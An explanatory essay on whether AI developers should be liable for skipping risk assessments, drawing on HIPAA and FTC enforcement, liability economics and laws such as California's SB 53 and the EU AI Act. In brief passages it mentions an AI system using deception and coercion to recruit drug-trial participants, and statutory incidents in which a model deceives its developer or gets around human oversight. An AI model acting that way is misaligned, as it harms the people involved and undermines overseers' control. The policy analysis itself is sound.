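# Should AI developers be liable for failing risk-assessment duties? The evidence from HIPAA and FTC data-security enforcement

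## What does it mean to hold an AI developer liable for its process?

Process-based liability is legal responsibility for failing to take required steps, such as a risk assessment, whether or not harm results. Outcome-based liability arises only when harm occurs, and may or may not require proof of carelessness. Lawmakers who want artificial intelligence (AI) companies to take care can use either or both. Process-based laws typically impose a process duty, which requires companies to assess, document and manage risk but largely lets them choose their safeguards.

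Duties to assess and manage risk are common well beyond AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares British rules for online platforms and financial firms, data protection law and the EU's AI Act, and finds much the same four stages in each: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures, then repair and improve. New York's RAISE Act will apply this approach to developers of the most capable models from January 2027, requiring them to publish a safety framework and give regulators regular summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments (Cooley, *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk*, 2026).

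There is little direct evidence yet on how well this kind of liability works for AI. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) call the effectiveness of legal measures against such harms uncertain, and they consulted 24 experts to identify the most promising ones. Two US regulators have enforced comparable duties in data security for about two decades, and their record is the closest thing to a test of the idea.

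A hypothetical case shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose a statute requires every developer to assess in writing, before releasing a model, how that model might injure people. One company, Alder, releases a model without doing the assessment, and the model hurts nobody in its first year. Another company, Birch, brings in experienced testers, records the dangers they find, fixes what it can and then releases its model. Some months later, a user asks Birch's model a cleaning question phrased in a way no tester had thought to try. The model recommends mixing two products that give off a toxic gas, and the gas damages the user's lungs.

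Under process-based liability, Alder is liable because it broke the statute on the day of release, and a regulator can penalise it without waiting to see what the model does. Birch did what the statute required, so it is not liable under it. Under outcome-based liability, Alder is not liable because its model has hurt nobody. Birch may have to pay for the user's injury, depending on whether its precautions count as a defence.

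### Negligence, strict liability and penalties

Precautions do count in negligence, the part of tort law under which people sue those whose carelessness injured them. The textbook chapter *Negligence Torts*, from VCU Pressbooks, sets out the four elements of a claim: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by failing to act as a reasonable person would, the breach caused the injury, and the injury did real damage.

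Birch's user can easily show damage, and duty is seldom a problem in practice, so the dispute would be over breach. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi describes the usual standard as what a reasonably prudent person with similar knowledge and skills would have done. That gives Birch a strong defence, though perhaps not a complete one. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan rejects the view that a developer escapes liability whenever nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour. A court could find that it was careless to release the model at all with a large danger still unresolved. If Birch's own assessment had described such a danger, documenting it diligently would hardly excuse the release.

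Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand and a blaster whose dynamite showers someone with rubble. Both must pay, however careful they were. Birch would also have to pay under such a rule, regardless of how good its testing was. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes two routes to strict liability in American law. One applies to unusual activities that stay highly risky even when people take reasonable care, and the other applies to commercial sellers of defective products.

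Neither route clearly covers AI. On Ramakrishnan's reading, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, partly because state courts have not settled whether software is a product. Weil wants strict liability for harms from AI models and argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits should have the leading role that others would give to regulators.

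A regulatory penalty differs from both in that a public authority shows that a company broke a rule, and the company pays the state. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish three ways the law can influence a developer: requiring safety practices in advance, penalising companies that fail to comply, and awarding damages once harm has occurred. Process-based liability combines the first two and can apply without an award of damages.

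Negligence law and a process duty both examine how a company behaved, but only negligence requires a victim. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket, but nobody can win a negligence suit, because risky conduct without injury is not negligence in the legal sense. Likewise, a process duty is the legal basis for penalizing Alder's risky conduct even though it injured nobody.

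The victim must also prove causation, which is difficult when the fault is a missing assessment. Suppose someone is injured after Alder's model gives them the same advice about cleaning products. They would have to prove that Alder skipped the assessment and, as Ramakrishnan explains, that the testing would have made a difference, for instance because Alder would have added a safeguard or held the model back.

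Courts sometimes lighten the burden of proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case, a federal appeals court reasoned that when an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident follows, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. A regulator enforcing the duty to assess risk does not have to prove that the failure to assess caused an accident.

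### Three uses of a process record

A process duty produces a record of the risk assessment, the test results behind it, and the decisions that followed. The law can use that record in three ways, and a process duty may work for one use but fail for another.

Alder's case shows the simplest form of process liability, in which not having the record is itself an offence. The regulator checks whether the assessment exists and, under a more demanding statute, whether it is adequate. The economic case for acting before harm occurs rests largely on harms that lawsuits deter poorly, such as those too large for any company to pay for. It also assumes that assessments lead companies to act on the risks they find. If companies seldom do, fining them for missing or inadequate assessments does little to prevent harm.

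A legislature can instead let the record protect the company from lawsuits. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls ordinary tort liability the "stick" and immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure the "carrot". The protection may be a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. A milder version is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court must conclude, for example, that the company took reasonable care unless the other side disproves it. California's SB 813, described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), proposed to shield developers that complied with third-party standards.

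With a full safe harbour, Birch's injured user might recover nothing. That result is hard to defend unless the process behind the record prevents injuries, so using the record this way requires the strongest evidence that it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that a safe harbour tied to set standards gives companies less reason to exceed them, and that safety practice could become fixed while knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage.

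Without such a statute, the record is evidence in an ordinary negligence suit, and either side may use it. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can count as proof of carelessness. Choi calls compliance with official safety standards persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof. Voluntary standards can also matter, because US courts ask what practice is reasonable and not merely what is common. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this point to the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

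The record can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that injured people have long been able to use a manufacturer's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew. They compare AI developers with the tugboat operators whom courts expected to listen for storm warnings once radio receivers were available, even if this was not customary in the trade. In their view, a developer with a risk assessment is arguably in a worse position, because it already has the warning, while the tugboat operators had never acquired the radios to receive one. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US government's NTIA, also observes that better documentation makes it easier to bring a case, but adds that it helps developers that can point to a defensible process.

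Both sides are arguing over safety testing in just this way in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a current lawsuit filed in August 2025 after a teenager died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and cited its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan draws on this and similar cases, and sees a perverse effect. A company that investigates its risks may later be able to prove its diligence, but it also gives opposing lawyers evidence that it knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. A narrowly self-interested company might therefore prefer not to investigate.

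A process duty could correct that, because a company that must investigate has less freedom to stay ignorant. Ramakrishnan ends by calling for such a legal requirement, with independent parties empowered to check the work.

Whether a risk-assessment duty is useful therefore depends on its legal effect. Suppose companies write candid assessments and then change nothing. If the law penalizes companies for failing to write assessments, the duty has achieved little. If writing one gives a company immunity, the duty is harmful because it protects careless companies. But if assessments can be used as evidence, the duty could be valuable, because an injured person could show a court exactly which warning the company ignored. That benefit disappears if the assessments are bland. AI Frontiers uses the phrase "accountability theatre" for companies that focus on paperwork at the expense of real improvements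 in safety.

### HIPAA and the FTC as a test

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US law on the privacy and security of medical information. Its Security Rule has bound most hospitals, doctors and health insurers since 2005. It requires them, among other things, to carry out a risk analysis, meaning an "accurate and thorough" assessment of threats to electronic health data. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, enforces the rule through money penalties and corrective action plans. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), OCR began an initiative at the end of 2024 aimed at organisations that fail to conduct the analysis properly. That failure is very close to Alder's offence.

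The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It has no equivalent of the Security Rule for companies in general, but since the early 2000s it has treated a failure to protect customers' information with reasonable security as an unfair or deceptive practice in itself. Security is legally reasonable if the safeguards fit the risk, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) recounts that the agency has brought scores of these cases, although its authority to do so is uncertain.

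These two programmes suit the question because they have run long enough for results to show and, like most proposals for AI, rely on a flexible standard. They also operate in a field where experts disagree about good practice. Choi remarks that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have produced sharp divisions and little evidence that any one approach is safer.

Some of the harms are also recorded. California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information in 2002, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Their second essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), notes that organisations historically had no duty to report most ransomware attacks, espionage or attacks that knock a service offline, and mostly did not disclose them. The breach figures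 are therefore a skewed sample of the damage.

Reading such a record fairly means asking three separate questions about any process duty.

A document on file does not settle whether a company performed its risk assessment. Cyber insurers have relied on questionnaires about security practices, and Schwarcz and Wolff describe how little the answers can reveal. For example, a company may truthfully report that it asks users for a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to turn the feature on for some old accounts.

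It is hard to tell whether performing a risk assessment lowers risk. Companies that assess their risks well may also have more money and better engineers, and those advantages, rather than the assessment, could explain most of any lower breach rate among them. The data needed to separate these explanations is often missing. Even insurers, who can study their own claims files, cannot always tell which safeguards were in place when an incident happened. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this partly to lawyers overseeing the investigations, who sometimes do not want the information recorded because it could surface in a lawsuit.

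The answers affect each other. If few organisations ever carried out a proper risk analysis, we can learn little from a poor security record about whether risk analysis works, but a great deal about enforcement.

Companies have other reasons to protect data, including pressure from customers and insurers and fear of embarrassment, and some would have assessed their risks without a statute. Showing that the law had an effect therefore requires a comparison, for example between organisations that the duty covered and similar ones that it did not, or between the years before and after a penalty. A count of reported breaches is not enough. It may rise because attacks increase or because more organisations report their breaches, and it does not show how those organisations would have fared without the duty.

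## Why penalise a missing risk assessment instead of waiting for harm?

If a company expects to pay for every injury it causes, it already has a reason to look for dangers and fix those worth fixing, without a regulator reviewing its paperwork. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the standard version of this argument. Society does best when the sum of companies' spending on care and the expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) is as low as possible. Under strict liability, a company bears both costs, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts set the required level of care correctly, because a company that meets it owes nothing.

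The economic case for a process duty starts from how real liability departs from this ideal. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal article 1984), Shavell names four things that decide whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

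### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each company is must hold them all to one standard. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that the safer companies then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Liability leaves the decision about how much care to take to whoever knows the situation best, such as the owner of a tree that might fall on a neighbour's garage. This advantage shrinks when a regulator has specialist knowledge that companies lack, as with some medical and environmental risks. AI developers know their own models better than an agency does, but a government may know more about how terrorists could misuse them.

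Regulation has an advantage over liability after the fact when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once a possible harm exceeds its assets, making the harm worse costs it nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell's examples include dam collapses and nuclear accidents. Weil applies the point to AI in the magazine Noema. If a system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to guard against even more deaths.

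A low chance of a lawsuit weakens liability in the same way. Someone with lung cancer may not know whether their workplace caused it, and when a harm is spread across many people, each may have lost too little to make suing worthwhile. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an AI example in which a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

In Shavell's model, a company that faces only liability chooses the level of care that minimises this sum:

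cost of care + (chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

A company deciding how much to spend on care considers the damages it expects to pay, but society bears the full harm whether or not anyone sues. The company therefore spends too little on care whenever lawsuits are uncertain or the harm exceeds its assets.

Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator must keep checking companies that may never hurt anyone. Even so, Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar that reaches a victim.

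Lawmakers can combine safety rules with liability for harm. Shavell gives an example in which companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If the companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone works better than that standard, and combining liability with a lower standard of $70 works better still. If they have $60,000 and the chance is 50%, the $86.12 standard works better than liability, and adding liability to it makes no difference. Adding liability to a standard helps only if it is strong enough to make some companies take more care than the standard requires.

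### A $20 million precaution

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer that skipped its assessment, could take a precaution costing $20 million a year that would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million, so society would gain $50 million for the $20 million spent.

That makes the precaution reasonable under the Hand formula, a common test of negligence. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the injury times the loss (B < P × L). If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, the burden should be less than the reduction in expected loss, which here is $50 million. Hand also decided the 1932 tugboat case, where the court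 compared the cost of a working radio with the value of the lost cargo, according to *Catastrophic Liability*.

Alder's own calculation is different. If it can pay at most $10 billion, strict liability applies and someone always sues, spending $20 million would only cut its expected damages from $10 million a year to $5 million. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Alder's situation | What the $20 million precaution saves Alder each year |
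|---|---|
| Can pay the full $100 billion | $50 million |
| Can pay $10 billion | $5 million |
| Can pay $10 billion, and victims sue half the time | $2.5 million |
| Can pay $10 billion, and risks a $1 million fine with a 50% chance of detection | $5.5 million |
| Can pay $10 billion, and risks a $30 million fine with a 50% chance of detection | $20 million |

Damages give Alder too little incentive here because the harm is so large. If the harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth ten times as much to society but no more to Alder, which couldn't pay the extra damages. A company that could pay $40 billion would break even on the precaution, so a few of the richest technology firms might take it for fear of damages alone.

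A small process penalty is also too weak. The $1 million fine adds only $0.5 million to Alder's incentive. To make the precaution worthwhile, the fine would have to exceed $30 million, or $150 million if the regulator caught only one violation in ten. Alder could pay either sum, and a regulator can impose the fine before any harm occurs. A court has to wait for a catastrophe and then try to collect $100 billion from a company that has $10 billion. Penalising the omission can therefore work where damages cannot, but only if the fine is large enough and the regulator catches enough violations.

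### Requiring a plan

The fine in the example punishes Alder for omitting the precaution itself. To impose that fine, a regulator has to know which precaution Alder should have taken, and regulators often don't know this when a technology is new.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that the case for requiring companies to plan is strongest when a regulator can't use either of two alternatives. It can specify equipment or methods if companies resemble one another and their technology is stable. It can limit results, such as emissions, if it can measure them cheaply.

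Meat processing is one of their examples. Inspectors can't easily detect microbes by looking at carcasses and smelling them, so rules from 1996 made each US meat and poultry company identify the hazards in its own process, set limits at the points where it could control them, and keep records of its checks. Frontier AI seems to fit the description as well. Nobody can measure a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe by counting catastrophes, and last year's safeguards may not suit this year's models.

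However, a company can plan precautions without taking them, and Coglianese and Lazer separate the penalty for failing to plan from the penalty for failing to carry out the plan. Suppose an assessment would cost Alder $400,000 and the $1 million fine now applies to skipping it. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $500,000, so Alder does the assessment. It discovers the $20 million precaution, calculates that taking it would save only $5 million, and files the report without taking the precaution. Alder has complied fully, but the risk is unchanged. This is one route to symbolic compliance, in which a company satisfies the form of a rule without changing the practice the rule targets.

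A duty to plan can be enough when companies simply haven't looked for worthwhile fixes. If the assessment had revealed a fix that cost $3 million and saved Alder $5 million in expected damages, Alder would have made it, and a $1 million fine would have been enough. Coglianese and Lazer put a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals in this category. The law requires companies to plan how to use less of these chemicals, but not to follow the plan. In one study, about 80% of the surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure relies on the companies' own reports and does not show how many projects they would have carried out anyway.

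Coglianese and Lazer think it is probably more common for companies to lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act, in which case the regulator has to enforce both. Enforcing only action can backfire. In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $1 million saving, and a 10% chance that it will reveal a public benefit that the regulator would force the company to provide at a cost of $2 million. The company does better not to plan. A company that does plan has a reason to hide the expensive options.

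Enforcing both steps takes expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 federal audit that found meat inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate companies' plans. More detailed rules would make the inspectors' job easier, but they would also remove the flexibility that justified asking for plans. A regulator that asks for plans when it does not know the right safeguards may also be unable to recognise a good plan.

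### Competing views on AI liability

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter harms too large to pay for, and would therefore combine strict liability with punitive damages for near misses, where a system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system uses deception and coercion to recruit people for a drug trial, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

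Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the goal is for developers' expected payments to match the harm they expect to cause. The size of the award must therefore also depend on how often near misses occur. Shavell's general rule is that if an injurer pays for only one harm in four, damages should be four times the harm.

This could work on Alder. Suppose near misses happen in 1% of years and the precaution also halves their frequency. A punitive award of $9 billion for each near miss would cost Alder an expected $90 million a year without the precaution and $45 million with it. That $45 million saving, plus the $5 million saved on ordinary damages, gives Alder the full $50 million incentive. But if near misses were as rare as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $90 billion, which Alder could not pay. Even if each near miss cost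 Alder everything it owned, the precaution would pay for itself only if near misses were at least three times as common as catastrophes.

Weil concedes that the scheme depends on such warning shots. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might work hard to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, which is difficult to estimate. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate catastrophic risk, and must do so before any system has failed, while a jury can learn from the failure it is judging. Existing doctrine is also an obstacle because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the compensation.

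Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion and could verify the precaution would have reason to cut Alder's premium by about $50 million, more than enough to make the precaution worthwhile for Alder. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually cap their coverage and might be unable to insure risks like these. An insurer that checked precautions would do much of a process regulator's work, with its own money at stake.

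Choi has a different objection to strict liability. In theory, strict liability forces the party with the best information to use it. But Choi argues that if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them. Choi prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems, while other approaches focus on the technology.

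Negligence gives Alder a stronger incentive. A careful company owes nothing, so taking the precaution would save Alder all $10 million of its expected damages rather than half. But the precaution costs $20 million, and the saving depends on a court treating it as part of reasonable care. Choi suggests that a "customary care" standard, like the one for doctors, may suit AI better while methods are changing quickly. Developers would then be liable only for departing from established practice. If no other developer took the precaution, Alder could omit it without being negligent, even if the Hand formula implied that reasonable care required it.

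Weil sees this as a general weakness of negligence, which gives developers little reason to look for safeguards that are not yet established. Shavell's analysis supports the point, since courts have trouble setting a standard of care that covers things like research spending. Weil and Choi disagree partly about whether developers could find affordable safeguards if they had more money at stake.

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that developers already have considerable exposure under existing tort law. For instance, a company may be liable if a model it is testing writes a computer worm that escapes because of poor containment. They want liability to supplement regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. One reason is that the companies keenest to release a model may be those that most underestimate its dangers. If Alder wrongly believed that the yearly chance of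 catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, it would expect the precaution to save it only $0.5 million. An honest assessment might correct that belief, and a rule requiring the precaution would bind Alder whatever it believed.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that tort law is a good fit for software. Developers have long disclaimed liability in their terms of service, and lawyers have struggled to say what a careful programmer must do. Ball thinks AI may well break through this "liability wall" and fears this would harm innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) formalise this worry in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. When courts make errors, lawsuits become unpredictable and discourage useful activity, so it can be better to set safety standards in advance and reduce the penalties for companies that meet them.

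One of Ball's alternatives is for AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and their business customers. But most victims of Alder's $100 billion harm would have no contract with Alder, and Ball says the scheme alone probably would not cover catastrophes. Ball also thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of investing to prevent them. If so, even $5 million overstates the incentive, and a modest fine that could come next year might influence a company more than a ruinous but unlikely judgment.

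### Predictions about data security

Each of these arguments implies something about what the HIPAA and FTC enforcement records should look like, though none is a forecast about either. Data security is a milder test than Alder's catastrophe because companies can more often pay for the harm. The bigger obstacle is suing successfully. Choi reports that scholars often complain that courts dismiss privacy claims as too speculative. If they are right, penalties that do not require a victim could address cases that lawsuits miss.

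If Coglianese and Lazer's theory is right, fines would lead companies to do risk analyses wherever the expected fine exceeds the cost of doing one. Security would improve mainly where fixes are cheap or where the regulator checks that companies act on their findings. Elsewhere, many companies would document their risks accurately but not fix them.

Weil's argument implies that organisations will adopt well-established safeguards and do no more, and that their efforts will depend more on what a breach would cost them than on how the rules are worded. If van der Merwe and colleagues are right, a risk-assessment duty is likely to work better alongside a real threat of lawsuits than alone.

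Choi's view suggests that enforcement will work best against practices that every expert condemns, and less well where experts disagree. Choi recommends listing the worst practices in AI, as the FTC and others have begun to do for cybersecurity. Ball's doubts about defining careful software development imply that companies will struggle to tell what "reasonable" security requires. If managers also disregard extreme losses, companies will probably be better prepared for routine breaches than for rare, enormous ones.

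## What do AI laws and bills make developers answerable for?

California and New York have made developers of the most capable AI models answerable for their safety process. Several newer bills would instead make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. The laws and bills also differ in who decides whether a developer's precautions are good enough; in California, it is largely the developer.

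### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. The heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers.

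SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. Birch's user, who breathed toxic gas after following a model's cleaning advice, falls far outside that definition, as does the single death at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

A large developer must first write and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, the safeguards it applies when they are, and how it reviews both before releasing the model. It must also describe how it uses recognised standards and outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights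 (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it responds to safety incidents. The framework must also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. The remaining topics are internal governance and how the developer updates the framework, which it must review at least once a year.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use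 of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that leaves someone hurt. They also include a model deceiving its developer and subverting the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by January 1, 2027.

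SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so employees are an important check on whether these documents are accurate. Developers may not retaliate against staff who report serious dangers or violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the section does not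 mention them.

None of this money goes to people a model has injured. Compliance also doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits by injured people. It might do so under Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that would shield some developers, or under the presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's 2024 AI law.

### Does SB 53 reward modest promises?

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its commitments but sets no minimum for what it must commit to. Suppose Alder and Birch are both large developers. In its framework, Birch promises eight weeks of outside testing before every release. Alder covers the same ten topics in its framework but promises only the testing it considers appropriate. Both then release a model after six weeks of testing. Birch has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while Alder has kept to its own and would have done so even with only a few hours of testing.

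Coglianese and Lazer's analysis suggests that developers will have a reason to plan less if a regulator can make them act on their plans. A large developer in California must write a framework, but it can write one that obliges it to do very little. It can also lower its standards later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The problem may be smaller than it looks. The attorney general could argue that an extremely vague framework does not describe an approach, and so is not the "compliant document" that the statute requires. Because the frameworks are published, customers, insurers and journalists can also compare Alder's promises with Birch's.

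Negligence law also discourages modest frameworks. A court asks what precautions were reasonable, regardless of what the company promised, and Birch's framework would be useful evidence that eight weeks of outside testing was practical. If Alder's model injured someone, a modest framework might do Alder more harm than good.

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large under SB 53, so companies have little reason to weaken their frameworks to avoid it. But a penalty that small is probably also too small to make them keep expensive promises. Alder needed the threat of a fine above $30 million to take its $20 million precaution. Even if its framework promised that precaution, SB 53 could provide enough incentive only if the attorney general could count more than 30 separate violations a year, and the penalty section does not explain how to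 count them.

For now, the law probably gives more weight to honesty than to safety. Developers take a legal risk if they misdescribe their precautions, which has some value because outsiders can hardly judge a safety process if the published account is wrong. Critics have already accused developers of breaking their frameworks, so the attorney general may have to decide how binding these commitments are.

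### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set the standard itself rather than leaving it to the developer. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to undergo an independent audit every year.

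Under that bill, Alder could not have defended testing for only one afternoon by saying it had promised no more than that. The attorney general could have argued that the testing was unreasonable, and a court would have decided whether it was.

SB 1047's penalties were also larger. A developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill therefore combined a process duty with penalties that depended partly on the outcome.

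In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53 kept a computing threshold but dropped the general duty of care, the audits and the larger penalties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Several trade associations still opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, according to Morrison Foerster.

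### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way between its introduction and its final form. The version before the legislature in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to AI Frontiers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The attorney general enforces the act, and the maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

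The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its reporting deadline is stricter than SB 53's, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. A standing office could build the expertise that Coglianese and Lazer found lacking among meat inspectors. But New York, like California, largely lets developers choose their own safety commitments, so they have a similar incentive to promise little.

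The EU's AI Act gives the regulator more say. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. It must also assess systemic risks, and must mitigate them whether or not it has promised to.

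The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, as in California, but also to define in advance which risk levels they would accept and to justify that choice. They must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, so officials can question a weak assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

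These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, tell a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

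The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. Of the three laws, only the AI Act has a maximum that could easily persuade Alder to take its $20 million precaution. Whether it would depends on officials recognising that the precaution is missing and being willing to impose a large fine. They have had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too little time to know whether they will.

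### Bills that make developers pay for harm

All three laws can penalise a developer even if it has hurt nobody. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would instead base liability on injury. It would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers responsible for ensuring that using them injures nobody. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers could be liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot. The bill covers general-purpose, customer-service and companion chatbots, and applies to businesses that distribute them.

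Birch's records of careful testing would therefore be no defence against its injured user's claim. The bill also includes rules that apply even if no one is injured, such as a general two-year limit on keeping chat logs, with civil penalties of $5,000 per violation. In mid-November, the bill was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, including offences involving children. It would excuse companies that made reasonable efforts to prevent the violations. A company's safety records would be central to that defence.

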